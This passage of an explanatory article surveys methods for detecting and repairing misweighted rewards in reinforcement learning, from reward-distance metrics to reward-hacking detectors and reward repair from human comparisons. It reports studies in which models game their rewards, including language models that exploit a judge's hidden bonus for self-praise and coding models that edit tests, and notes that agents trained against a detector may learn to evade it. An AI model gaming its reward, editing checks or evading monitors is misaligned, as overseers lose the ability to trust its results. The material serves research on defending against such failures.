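It can be hard to pinpoint when the reward starts to diverge from the true objective. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied six training runs in which the judge's score included a hidden bonus for features such as self-praise or a certain tone. Reward hacking began anywhere from step 68 to step 478, so an auditor who stopped watching at step 400 would have missed two of the six cases. Even though the researchers knew the hidden bonus, they could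 only narrow each start to a range, which covered 4 steps in one run and 142 in another.

If a weight was wrong from the beginning, the curves may never diverge. The agent's fitness and the proxy can both rise to a mediocre level and stay there, so the auditor needs an estimate of how well a good agent would do. The plot also fails if the separate measure shares the proxy's fault, as when a developer uses one kind of user approval to check another.

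### Split the agent's expectations by component

A plot can reveal a problem without showing which weight is responsible. Value function decomposition can narrow the search. An ordinary agent may learn one estimate, Q(s, a), of the reward that will follow if it takes action a in state s. With decomposition, it learns a separate estimate for each reward component and combines them using the reward weights:

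Q(s, a) = θ1·Q1(s, a) + θ2·Q2(s, a) + ...

Suppose an Ent that learns this way has to choose between walking to the coins and to the plants. The table gives the weighted reward it expects for each.

| Component | Walk to the coins | Walk to the plants |
|---|---|---|
| Offspring | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Coins | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Food | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Total | 7.0 | 6.5 |

The Ent walks to the coins. Offspring make up most of the expected reward, but without the offspring component the Ent would still choose the coins, by 3.0 to 2.4. Without the coin component it would choose the plants, by 5.6 to 4.6. The coin weight therefore determines the choice, although coins contribute less to the total.

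MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, call this effect a component's influence. For continuous actions, such as the force applied to a robot's joint, they calculate how removing the component would change the adjustment that learning makes to the action. Because the total value is a weighted sum of the components' values, a component's influence is proportional to its weight multiplied by how steeply its value changes with the action.

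MacGlashan and colleagues applied the method to a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward over obstacles and loses reward for falling. Early in training, the robot often stood still. The penalty for falling had far more influence than the reward for moving forward, and the robot predicted almost no forward progress. They then trained new robots with a weight of 0.01 on falling and raised it to 1 during training. These robots made significantly more progress early on than robots with a constant weight.

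In a second case, a simulated spacecraft earned a reward for landing, plus smaller rewards for its position, angle and velocity that were meant only to guide it. The guiding rewards kept a large influence throughout training, which MacGlashan and colleagues take as a sign that the agent may rely on them too much. Several other reward components never had much influence, so the designers could consider removing or changing them.

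Comparing each reward component's predicted and actual values can also show that a weight is not at fault. The spacecraft agent's predictions of the landing reward were wrong just after touchdown. The simulator gave the reward many steps later, and the agent's observations did not change in the meantime, so the agent could not predict when the reward would come. The predictions improved when the observations also included how long the craft had been still.

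An auditor can check for drift by plotting each reward component's share of the total influence over time. A component deserves a closer look if it gains influence while fitness stays flat or falls, or if it matters for survival but has almost no influence. High influence alone does not prove an error, since the component may reward something that improves fitness.

The method needs a reward that comes in separate, named parts, which a reward model trained on human ratings usually lacks. It also describes only the current policy. An auditor can lower the coin weight in the table and see the Ent's next choice change, but the table doesn't show what the Ent would do after learning from the new weight. Adding decomposition can also affect how well the agent learns. A simple version learned worse than the ordinary algorithm, and MacGlashan and colleagues needed two modifications to match it.

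### Change what one resource is worth

Psychologists have an established test of whether an animal's behaviour follows the current value of what it earns. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for and a control group an aversion to the free food. Experimenters usually create such an aversion by injecting lithium chloride, which makes rats ill after eating. When the rats could press the lever again, this time without receiving food, those with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control group.

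The test must withhold the food, because a rat that still received it could learn directly that pressing the lever now led to something unpleasant. Without the food, a rat has reason to press less only if it connects the lever with the food and the food with its new, lower worth. The control group rules out the possibility that illness makes rats press less in general. A later test confirmed that the two groups had aversions of similar strength.

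*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* describes studies in which rats changed their behaviour when food was devalued after moderate training, but kept pressing the lever when it was devalued after extended training. The paper simulates the same schedule with an artificial agent, devaluing the food by changing its reward from 1 to −1.

Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, show how an auditor can tell a habit from an outdated valuation. Their rats had two levers, one for food pellets and one for vanilla-flavoured sugar water. A reward became available every 15 seconds on average for one group and every 90 seconds for the other. One of the two rewards was then paired with illness. In a test without rewards, the rats used to infrequent rewards pressed less on the lever for that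 reward, while the rats used to frequent rewards pressed both levers about equally. When the rewards came back, both groups pressed less for the one that had made them ill, so the rats used to frequent rewards had learned to dislike it and had kept pressing out of habit.

The difference between the groups is less certain than it sounds, because a direct test of whether they reacted differently gave p = 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The group with frequent rewards had also received more rewards in total, 1,400 compared with the other group's 470. When the researchers reversed these totals in a second experiment, both groups passed.

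An auditor can run a similar test by changing a resource's effect on fitness but not its appearance. With the Ents, the auditor would let vitamins fall as before but remove their benefit, then track both the reward weight and the behaviour.

| Does the weight follow? | Does the behaviour follow? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The agent passes |
| Yes | No | The policy is out of date |
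| No | Yes | Another part of the agent compensates for the weight |
| No | No | The update rule is slow, lacks experience or gets faulty feedback |

The auditor can score the behaviour with an index from *Chronic alcohol drinking persistently suppresses thalamostriatal excitation of cholinergic neurons*. The index is the number of times the agent chooses the non-devalued resource minus the number of times it chooses the devalued one, divided by the total number of choices. An agent that chooses the non-devalued resource 90 times and the devalued one 30 times scores (90 − 30)/120 = 0.5. A score near zero means the agent doesn't distinguish between them. In that study, the researchers repeated the test the next day with the other reward devalued, which helps keep a rat's preference for one food from being mistaken for an effect of devaluation.

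The timing of the test matters too. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) taught thirsty rats to perform two actions in a fixed order for sugar water. After illness, the rats performed the second action less but the first just as much. They cut back on the first only if they had tasted the sugar water again before the test. An auditor should therefore test an agent both before and after it has sampled the changed resource, and measure early and late steps of a task separately.

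Old preferences can stay hidden while an agent does well at its new task. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, then retrained most of them to find a different object. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, 100 times each, and recorded which object it reached first. Agents still valued features of the first goal, even those the second goal lacked. If the two goals shared a feature, agents valued the second goal's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. The choices were consistent enough that a single score per object predicted the preferred object in about 90% of held-out pairs.

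The reward in Brown and Young's second stage was correct, so the old values survived in the policy rather than in a reward weight. An auditor would see the same choices if a reward weight had preserved those values, and so has to inspect the weights to tell which happened.

Passing the test doesn't guarantee that an agent can handle other changes. *Predictive representations* (2024) points out that an agent could pass without planning, by storing a prediction of which states follow each action and combining it with the new rewards. Such an agent might still fail if the food stayed equally good but the route to it changed. The auditor should therefore test changes to the route as well as to the food's value.

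### Raise and lower one weight

Retraining copies of the agent takes a lot of compute, but it directly tests whether a component is overvalued or undervalued. The auditor trains one group with the component's current weight, one with half that weight and one with double, then compares their fitness. The auditor must turn off the update rule during the test, or it may move the weights back.

If fitness falls whether the weight is raised or lowered, the weight is probably close to a good value for this agent. If nothing changes, the weight may lie below a threshold like the one in the ten-hour example, so the auditor should try steps of more than one size.

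Chance makes small tests hard to interpret. Suppose that none of ten populations survives, as happened to Bailey's learners with fixed weights. If each population had a probability p of surviving, all ten would die out with probability (1 − p)^10. A 95% confidence interval allows a probability of 2.5% at each end, and

(1 − p)^10 = 0.025 gives p = 1 − 0.025^(1/10) ≈ 0.31

so a survival rate of up to 31% is still compatible with the result. More runs narrow the range, though slowly.

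| Runs, with no survivors | Highest survival rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 31% |
| 12 | 26% |
| 30 | 12% |
| 100 | 3.6% |

Large differences show up even in small tests. For eight survivors out of ten, the same method gives a range of 44% to 97%, well above the range for no survivors. But smaller differences are harder to detect. If three populations out of ten survive with the current weight and six out of ten survive with half of it, a gap at least that large would appear about 37% of the time even if the weight made no difference. The auditor would need about 40 runs with each weight to have an 80% chance of detecting a true change in survival from 30% to 60%.

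An auditor can reduce the number of runs by measuring something more informative than survival, such as the number of offspring, and by matching the agents, so that each pair has the same starting network and the same sequence of random events in the world. If the number of offspring varies between runs with a standard deviation of 20, detecting a difference of 5 takes about 250 runs for each weight with unmatched agents. If matching reduces the standard deviation of the difference within a pair to 8, a little over 20 pairs are enough. However, matched agents can soon diverge as they make different choices, so the auditor should check that matching does reduce the variation.

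Testing many weights raises the chance of a false alarm. Raising and lowering each of the Ents' six adjustable weights gives 12 comparisons. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%. An auditor should retest any positive result with new runs before acting on it.

Changing one weight at a time will miss errors that appear only when two weights change together. The result applies only to the learner and world tested.

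### Measure the distance between reward functions

An auditor who has a reward function they trust can compare the agent's reward function with it directly, without training anything. Doubling all the weights or adding a potential-based bonus changes the rewards but not the best policy, so subtracting one function's rewards from the other's isn't a reliable comparison. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced a distance that ignores such changes, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison).

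1. Choose a broad sample of transitions, each consisting of a state s, an action a and the next state s′.
2. Convert each reward function R to a standard form that removes any potential-based bonus. The formula is C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)], where the capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random.
3. Calculate the correlation ρ between the two standard forms across the sample.
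4. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

For example, the agent from earlier divides its day between foraging, collecting coins and doing nothing, with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The proxy gives 1 for foraging, c for coins and 0 for nothing. There is only one state, so step 2 just subtracts each reward function's average. If c = 0.3, the proxy's average is 0.433 and its standard form is 0.567, −0.133 and −0.433. The true reward's standard form is 0.667, −0.333 and −0.333. The correlation between the two standard forms is 0.956, so the distance is √(0.044/2) = 0.15.

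| Proxy reward for coins (c) | Correlation | EPIC distance | Best policy under the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Forage |
| 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.15 | Forage |
| 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.46 | Forage |
| 1.1 | 0.43 | 0.54 | Collect coins |
| 2 | 0 | 0.71 | Collect coins |

The distance grows smoothly, while the behaviour switches at c = 1. An auditor can therefore treat a growing distance as a warning, but can't tell from a distance of 0.5 whether the agent will behave badly.

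Gleave and colleagues proved that a small enough distance does limit the harm. The most true reward an agent can lose by following the best policy for the wrong reward function is

16 × K × (size of the true reward) × distance / (1 − γ)

where K is at least 1 and grows if the agents often make transitions that are rare in the sample. This limit is loose. If the reward at each step is always 1 or −1 and γ is 0.99, the total lies between −100 and 100, so no policy can lose more than 200. Even with K = 1, the formula gives more than 200 once the distance passes 0.125.

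In practice, the distance predicts results better than the formula suggests. Gleave and colleagues learned four reward functions for a task in which an agent must get around a wall to reach a goal. They added a fifth, Mirage, which they designed to fool such methods. It matches the true reward except near one distant spot, where the reward is higher than at the goal. An agent trained on the true reward scored −5.2.

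| Reward function | Distance, random behaviour | Distance, random and expert behaviour | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Inferred from an expert, using states only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Inferred from an expert, using states and actions | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

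When the sample contained only transitions from agents moving at random, Mirage looked better than any of the learned rewards, because those agents rarely reached the distant spot. A sample from the expert alone was even more misleading, giving Mirage a distance of 0.00005. Only the mixture of random and expert behaviour revealed the fault.

EPIC can also detect differences between rewards that would not show up in training. Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards that have the same best route across a grid when the agent never slips. The EPIC distance between them was 0.27, because the best route changes under one of them when slipping is likely.

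One criticism of step 2 is that many of its random pairs of states could never follow one another in the real environment. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward may be inaccurate for transitions unlike those in its training data, and proposes an alternative, DARD, which accounts for the transitions the environment allows.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduced a family of distances with stronger guarantees, called standardised reward comparison (STARC) metrics. Calculating one takes three steps.

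1. Convert each reward function to a standard form, for example by choosing a simple policy, such as acting at random, and calculating how much better or worse each action is than that policy's average.
2. Divide each standard form by its overall size.
3. Measure the distance between the results.

In the coin example, with common measures of size and distance, the STARC distance is twice the EPIC distance, so c = 0.3 gives 0.30. The methods differ when actions lead to different states, because STARC also ignores differences that average out over the states an action can lead to. A STARC distance is zero only if the two rewards rank all policies identically. It bounds the worst-case loss from above and below, so a large distance guarantees that the proxy badly misranks some pair of policies. EPIC gives no such lower bound.

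Across 49,152 pairs of random reward functions in small environments, STARC distances had a correlation of 0.856 with the true reward lost, compared with 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC. STARC was less accurate for a simulated robot arm, where the distance had to be estimated from samples. Two equivalent rewards had an estimated distance of about 0.9 instead of 0, though the method still ranked five reward functions in the expected order. To allow for this error, an auditor can add a potential-based bonus to a copy of the trusted reward and estimate the copy's distance from the original. The true distance is 0, so any distance measured is noise.

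These detection methods require a trusted reward. If an agent adjusts its own weights, an auditor can compare them with their starting values, but this only measures how far they have moved. A large change can be beneficial, as when RULE saved the Ents by moving their coin weight far from its starting value.

### Watch for disagreement and unusual behaviour

An auditor without a trusted reward can still look for drift by comparing several doubtful reward models. The auditor trains them on different parts of the rating data, from different random starting points, and scores the agent's behaviour with each. The models should mostly agree on behaviour similar to that in the ratings. If they begin to disagree as the agent's training continues, the agent has probably moved into situations where the ratings gave little guidance.

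Human choices determine only the differences between rewards, so two reward models can give very different scores and still agree completely. The auditor should therefore compare the gaps the models assign to pairs of answers to the same prompt. Suppose four models put a new answer ahead of an older one by 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 early in training, and later put the latest answer ahead by 2.1, −0.3, 1.6 and 0.2. The average gap has risen from 0.5 to 0.9, which looks like progress, but the models now disagree much more about the size of the gap, and one ranks the latest answer lower.

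Disagreement can't reveal an error that all the models share. If raters consistently preferred flattery, every model will reward it. (Developers can also use disagreement to reduce the reward itself, which is a remedy.)

Another approach is to look for unusual behaviour. In 2022 Pan and colleagues tested detectors that flag problematic policies by comparing them with a trusted policy, which people had judged acceptable. The detectors compared the probabilities that the two policies gave to each action in the same situations. Pan and colleagues scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen problematic policy a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

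| Fault in the proxy | Average difference from the trusted policy | Range of differences |
|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weight | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Traffic in a bottleneck, wrong weight | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Merging traffic, speed measured in too few places | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Merging traffic, speed in place of journey time | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Epidemic, political cost ignored | 0.45 | 0.88 |

No detector worked well everywhere. The average difference did best on wrong weights but was worse than chance for the epidemic, perhaps because the problematic policies there acted differently only at a few crucial moments. The numbers are rough because each row covers only 10 to 23 policies. The epidemic had 6 problematic policies and 7 acceptable ones, so its score of 0.45 means the detector ranked 19 of 42 pairs correctly.

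Detectors for language models now score higher. *RH-Detect* (2026) combined data from eleven public collections and found that ready-made language models scored between 0.817 and 0.962 on its main task. The four best models did worse on two of these collections, MALT and TRACE, which suggests that they have trouble with long tasks in which an agent uses tools. Extra training on labelled examples raised the average score, but the gains were uneven and did not carry over to other kinds of task.

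The setting can matter more than the detector. *hacktrace* (2026) tests ways of catching reward hacking while a model is still writing code. When the model could not edit the tests, asking a small language model to judge the code gave an AUROC of 0.995. When the model could edit them, the AUROC fell to 0.672. In that setting, one version of a specialised detector scored 0.962, and a version that did not have to run while the code was being written scored 0.998.

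When reward hacking is rare, a detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose it occurs in one episode in 1,000, and the detector catches 80% of those episodes and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In 100,000 episodes, the detector raises 80 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 7% of its alarms are correct. An auditor should ask for the share of cases caught at a fixed, low rate of false alarms.

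Episodes on which detectors disagree are worth reading by hand. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) ran six detectors and counted an episode as reward hacking if at least three flagged it. Only one or two detectors flagged 18.3% of the episodes labelled by this rule. These were often subtle or new forms of hacking that fitted no single category.

Detectors monitor an agent's behaviour rather than its weights, so they tend to miss an agent that pursues the wrong thing while behaving normally. An Ent that collects too many coins, for example, does nothing strange at any given moment. Detectors can also flag an agent because it is better than the trusted policy. If developers train an agent to avoid setting off a detector, it may learn to evade the detector instead of behaving well, so Pan and colleagues say detectors used this way must withstand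 deliberate attempts to fool them.

### When fitness takes too long to measure

Some harms take years to appear, and an auditor may have to decide before then. Without a fitness score, the auditor can still split value by component, compare reward functions and look for disagreement, but these methods can only suggest where to investigate.

To check for drift, an auditor can use an early measure that predicted fitness in past runs, such as the energy reserves of young Ents. This measure is also a proxy, so it should not be part of the training reward, and the auditor should compare it with actual fitness whenever that data becomes available.

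People may also be able to judge some episodes thoroughly even if they can't judge them all. If the auditor picks 300 at random and experts find no fault in any, the calculation used for the ten extinct populations shows that the fault rate is probably below 1.2%. Choosing at random matters because developers tend to look at episodes with high scores or obvious problems.

Gleave and colleagues suggest building a stand-in for the true reward once and comparing learned rewards against it. EPIC distances satisfy the triangle inequality, so if the stand-in is within 0.03 of the true reward and the agent's reward is within 0.05 of the stand-in, the agent's reward is within 0.08 of the true one. If no stand-in is available, they suggest grouping similar reward functions learned by different methods or from different data, since a large group is more likely to be correct than a reward that resembles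 no other.

To detect harm that appears late in life, an auditor can release a small group of agents well before the rest, with the same weights and in the same kind of world, and follow them until they die. With only ten agents, a fault that kills one in four would still go unseen about 6% of the time.

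## Correcting the weights or limiting the harm

An auditor who finds a wrong weight can either repair the reward or limit the agent's behaviour. Repairing the reward requires new information about the true objective, which can come from the designer, from people who compare examples of the agent's behaviour, or from measured fitness. Limiting the agent requires less information but leaves the wrong weight in place, so the harm can return when someone relaxes the limit or gives the agent more time.

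The simplest repair is to change the faulty weight. If copies of the agent did better with half the coin weight, the developers can halve it and retrain the agent. The repair methods below are for cases where nobody knows the right weight or the fault isn't in any named weight. They are worth the effort when people can recognise good behaviour, even if they can't write a formula for it. Limits suit an agent that is already in use while its developers look for the fault, or one whose failures would be too serious to risk. They work best with a good reference policy, because a poor one keeps the agent close to poor behaviour.

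### Treating the written reward as evidence

Designers choose reward weights with particular situations in mind, and those weights may be a poor guide to what they want elsewhere. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. In the paper's example, an engineer rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and keeping off the grass. The engineer never thought about lava, so the reward includes no penalty for it, and the robot drives into the lava.

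The method assumes that designers tend to write reward functions that produce truly good behaviour in the environment they had in mind. Write θ* for the true weights and θ̃ for the written ones. Then

P(θ̃ | θ*) ∝ exp(β × θ*·φ̃)

where φ̃ lists how much of each component an agent following the written weights would collect in the training environment. The product θ*·φ̃ is therefore the true reward it would earn there. A larger β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible set of true weights:

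P(θ* | θ̃) ∝ P(θ*) × exp(β × θ*·φ̃) / Z(θ*)

Z adds up the same exponential for every reward function the designer could have written.

For example, suppose a designer has tested an Ent only on choices between one unit of food, truly worth 1, and two coins. The designer could have written a reward that makes the Ent take the food or one that makes it take the coins, and chose the first. Suppose also that true weights of 0, 0.4 and 0.8 per coin seemed equally likely beforehand. With β = 5, the designer's choice changes their probabilities to 56%, 41% and 3%. A weight of 0.8 is unlikely because the two coins would then be worth 1.6, more than the food.

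Suppose the designer also wrote a weight of 0 for a berry that didn't grow in the training environment. True berry weights of −5, 0 and 5 would all have led to the same behaviour there, so the written 0 is no evidence for any of them over the others.

The agent must then plan with this uncertainty. The three berry weights average 0, the same weight the designer wrote, so an agent that maximised average reward would ignore the danger. Hadfield-Menell's robots instead choose the plan with the highest worst-case reward over a sample of possible weights. The worst case for the berry is −5, so the agent leaves it alone.

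Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on grids of dirt, grass and a target. The training grid was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the test grid was lava. In one version, the robot had a reward component for lava that never came up in training. In another, it had two sensors that had always agreed in training, but one classified lava as the target and the other as grass. Robots that inferred the true reward entered lava much less often than robots that took the written reward literally.

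The improvement persisted when the robots had no lava component and only 50 numerical readings for each square. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes labelled lava as the target.

The main drawback is that the agent avoids unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones. An Ent that planned this way would never discover a new vitamin. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the agent will need to ask its designer about unfamiliar things. The inference also requires solving a planning problem for each candidate reward function, and it treats designers' mistakes as random, although real designers may repeat the same mistake. The candidates must include the true reward or something close to it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that they can include kinds of reward function that the designer could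 not have written.

Designers can supply missing evidence by writing more than one reward function. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), designers write a separate reward for each of several environments, and the method combines them as separate observations. This took designers less work and led to better performance than writing one reward for all the environments together. In the berry example, it would help only if berries grew in at least one of those environments.

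### Repairing a reward with people's comparisons

A written reward may be right about most things and badly wrong about a few. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* introduces a method for this case called Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR). It keeps the written reward and learns a correction, g:

repaired reward = proxy reward + g

Each round has four steps.

1. Train a policy on the current repaired reward.
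2. Record episodes of this policy and of a reference policy.
3. Ask people which episode in each pair they prefer.
4. Fit g to all the comparisons so far, and start the next round.

Step 4 minimises a sum of three terms. The first is the usual error in predicting people's choices. The second penalises any correction to episodes in pairs that the original proxy ranked correctly. The third penalises corrections to the episode people preferred in pairs that the proxy ranked wrongly. The method therefore tends to fix a wrong ranking by lowering the reward of the less preferred episode. The second and third terms fade as comparisons accumulate, so they can't block a correction that the data clearly support.

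Suppose an agent can collect coins, forage nearby or forage at a distant patch. Their true values are 0, 2 and 4, but the proxy scores them 5, 3 and 4. The agent collects coins, the reference policy forages nearby, and people prefer foraging nearby. An ordinary reward model might fit this preference by raising the score for nearby foraging to 6, and the agent would forage nearby. PBRR would instead lower the score for coins to below 3. The agent would next try the distant patch, which is the best of the three options.

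The method can also stop too soon. If there were a fourth option that was truly worth 6 but that the proxy scored at 3.5, the agent would stay at the distant patch. People would rank the distant patch above foraging nearby, as the proxy does, so nothing would prompt a further correction.

The researchers tested PBRR on the traffic, epidemic, insulin and tomato-watering tasks that Laidlaw and colleagues had used, but rearranged the tomatoes to make that task harder. They compared it with learning a reward from scratch, learning a correction without the two extra terms, and keeping the agent near the reference policy. After two rounds, PBRR was ahead of all three in every task except traffic, where it tied with learning from scratch. By the end, it matched or beat every alternative in all four tasks and also beat the reference policy.

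After 1,800 comparisons in the tomato task, a reward model trained from scratch had learned to reward entering a square with a tomato. The agent stayed on one such square, although the true reward counted only the first visit to each tomato. The learned reward again treated a means as an end, even though the comparisons covered complete episodes.

All the comparisons came from a simulation based on the true reward, so the study doesn't show how well PBRR works with human judges. Each round used 361 comparisons for traffic and tomatoes, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for the epidemic. At a minute per comparison, one epidemic round would take a person 104 hours. In the tomato task, performance fell when the simulated judges became noisy enough that their accuracy on a pair they had labeled correctly 90% of the time dropped to 75%.

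PBRR worked about as well with a randomly initialised reference policy as with a good one, because the policy's role is to provide a contrast. But the method does need a reasonable starting reward function. When the researchers started from a random one in the tomato task, PBRR didn't reach near-optimal performance, and they suggest learning a reward function from scratch in such cases.

The researchers also trained new policies on the repaired rewards for longer than the policies used in the repair. Performance held up or improved on the traffic and epidemic tasks but eventually fell on the insulin task, probably because the extra training took the policy into situations that nobody had compared. The researchers recommend training a new policy for about as long as those used in the repair. A developer who needs to train for longer could run another round of comparisons on the new policy.

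### Staying near a reference policy

The KL penalty used in language-model training compares only action probabilities, so it can miss large differences in behavior over long tasks. Suppose that at each step an agent has a 0.1% chance of leaving a food patch for good. It then has about a 10% chance of leaving within 100 steps. If training raises the chance per step to 1%, the chance of leaving within 100 steps rises to 63%, although the action probabilities at each step have changed by less than one percentage point.

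Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise changes in how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. Their agent maximises

proxy reward − λ × √χ²

where χ² is their measure of distance from the reference policy. Their theory sets λ = σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy and r is the proxy's correlation with the true reward. A correlation of 0.8 gives a λ of 0.6σ, and 0.95 gives 0.31σ. A designer could estimate r by asking experts to score a sample of the reference policy's behaviour.

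The choice of χ² over KL also matters, because χ² is much harsher on behaviour the reference policy almost never shows. If the agent makes a situation 100 times more common than it was under the reference policy, that situation contributes 99 to the average that defines χ², but only ln(100) = 4.6 to the average that defines KL. Nobody can calculate the χ² penalty exactly in a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and estimate the penalty from its output.

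The table compares the usual KL penalty on action probabilities with the χ² penalty on states and actions. The "possible gain" is the difference in true reward between the reference policy and a policy trained directly on the true reward.

| Environment | True reward, KL on actions | Share of possible gain | True reward, χ² on states and actions | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −1.33 | 70% | −1.15 | 84% |
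| Epidemic | −12.20 | 1% | −11.17 | 11% |
| Insulin (thousands) | −73.4 | −3% | −47.6 | 86% |
| Tomato watering | 6.33 | 18% | 9.17 | 124% |

Both penalties prevented the collapse caused by training on the proxy alone, but the share of the possible gain they achieved varied widely. In the epidemic, even the better penalty lost 89% of it. The reference policy there imitated real governments' restrictions, and the best policy probably differed from them too much for the penalty to allow. The figure above 100% for tomatoes means training on the true reward hadn't found the best policy.

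These results are optimistic because Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and reported the one that did best on the true reward. A designer who can't measure the true reward can't choose the strength that way. Some versions were also unreliable. In the traffic experiment, a KL penalty on states alone had a median of −1.34 over five runs but a standard deviation of 22.6, so at least one run must have done very badly.

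For a language model that gives a single answer to each prompt, penalising states and actions is the same as penalising action probabilities. In this setting, switching from KL to χ² raised the true reward only from 16.81 to 16.94, compared with 16.37 for the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the difference to matter more for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

A reference policy can also go out of date. If vitamins turned into useless coins, a penalty for departing from the reference policy would keep the Ents close to a policy of collecting them. If the environment can change, someone has to check the fitness of the reference policy as well as the agent's.

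### Stopping the optimisation early

Another way to limit the harm is to stop training before the proxy and the true reward diverge. Karwowski and colleagues give a test for whether a gain in the proxy can be trusted. A designer who has an upper bound on the angle between the two rewards can stop at the first step that fails this test.

In the earlier example of an agent that divides its day between foraging, coins and doing nothing, this rule raises the true reward from 0 to 0.4. Foraging all day would have earned 1, so the agent still misses 60% of the possible reward, which only a better learned reward could recover.

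The rule prevented the rise and fall in all the simulated cases that Karwowski and colleagues tried. It also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. It loses reward because it stops as soon as any true reward within the allowed angle could start to fall, even if most would keep rising. Losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

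Overestimating the angle makes the rule stop training too soon but keeps the guarantee, while underestimating it can remove the protection entirely. If the designer in the example had believed the angle was at most 18° when it was really 63°, training would have continued until the agent collected coins all day. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements, or from the method and amount of data used to learn the reward. They recommend their stopping methods mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

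The calculation also requires knowing how often the policy takes each action in each state. In a large environment, developers can only estimate this from sample episodes, which takes a lot of computation and gives noisy results. If they can measure fitness during training, it is simpler to keep the version of the agent with the highest fitness and test it again on new episodes to check that its score wasn't luck.

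### Discounting uncertain reward

An agent can also give less credit to rewards it has reason to doubt. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, scores each action by

score = μ / (1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h))

where μ is the average value estimated by several networks, σ_m is how much the networks disagree, and σ_h is how much human raters disagree about the reward. Singha set λ to 2 and both α and β to 0.5.

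Suppose collecting coins has an average value of 6, with σ_m = 1 and σ_h = 2, and foraging has a value of 3, with both disagreements at 0.2. Coins score 6/4 = 1.5 and foraging scores 3/1.4 = 2.1, so the agent forages.

The formula fails when values are negative. An action worth −6 with the same large disagreements would score −1.5, and one worth −3 with the small ones would score −2.1, so the agent would choose the worse and less certain action. Singha's proof that the score behaves sensibly covers only positive values, so a designer whose rewards include penalties should subtract an amount for uncertainty instead of dividing.

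Singha tested the method on grids with a goal worth 10 and traps that appeared to be worth 4. On the largest grid, a standard agent visited traps 4,290 times in the last 100 episodes, while the discounting agent visited them 274 times, or 93.6% fewer. Three more conservative learning methods made no real difference.

The test favours the method, though, because Singha simulated the human raters and made one especially inconsistent about traps, which gave the agent a strong hint about where the traps were. A comparison on the smallest grid is more informative. Trap visits fell from 16.2 to 4 when the agent used only the networks' disagreement, and to about zero when it used both kinds of disagreement. Measuring disagreement without discounting the reward left visits at 13.5.

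The discounting agent may also have avoided the traps without doing the task. Its true return on the smallest grid was −4.0, which is what an agent would get by walking for all 40 steps, at −0.1 per step, without reaching the goal. On the largest grid, an agent that always reached the goal would have averaged at least 2, even with no trap rewards, but Singha reports 1.23. Singha also reports a gap of 3.2 between observed and true return, although the two returns given, 9.1 and −4.0, differ by 13.1.

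Training several networks took two to three times as much computing as training one. Like other methods based on disagreement, discounting also misses errors that all the raters and networks share.

### Design choices for agents that keep adjusting their weights

Most of these remedies are for a reward that stays fixed between repairs. An agent that keeps adjusting its own weights could undo a repair, so its update rule needs safeguards too. Researchers have tested some possible safeguards in simulations, but others are only reasonable inferences.

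A fixed anchor component gives the other weights a stable scale. Bailey's anchor is pain, and an early death always carries a penalty of 1. An anchor doesn't stop the other weights from rising together. If they all doubled, death would matter half as much relative to them, and the Ents might become more reckless. A designer could prevent this by also capping the sum of the other weights. Bailey kept the pain weight fixed in every experiment, so the results don't show how much the anchor contributed.

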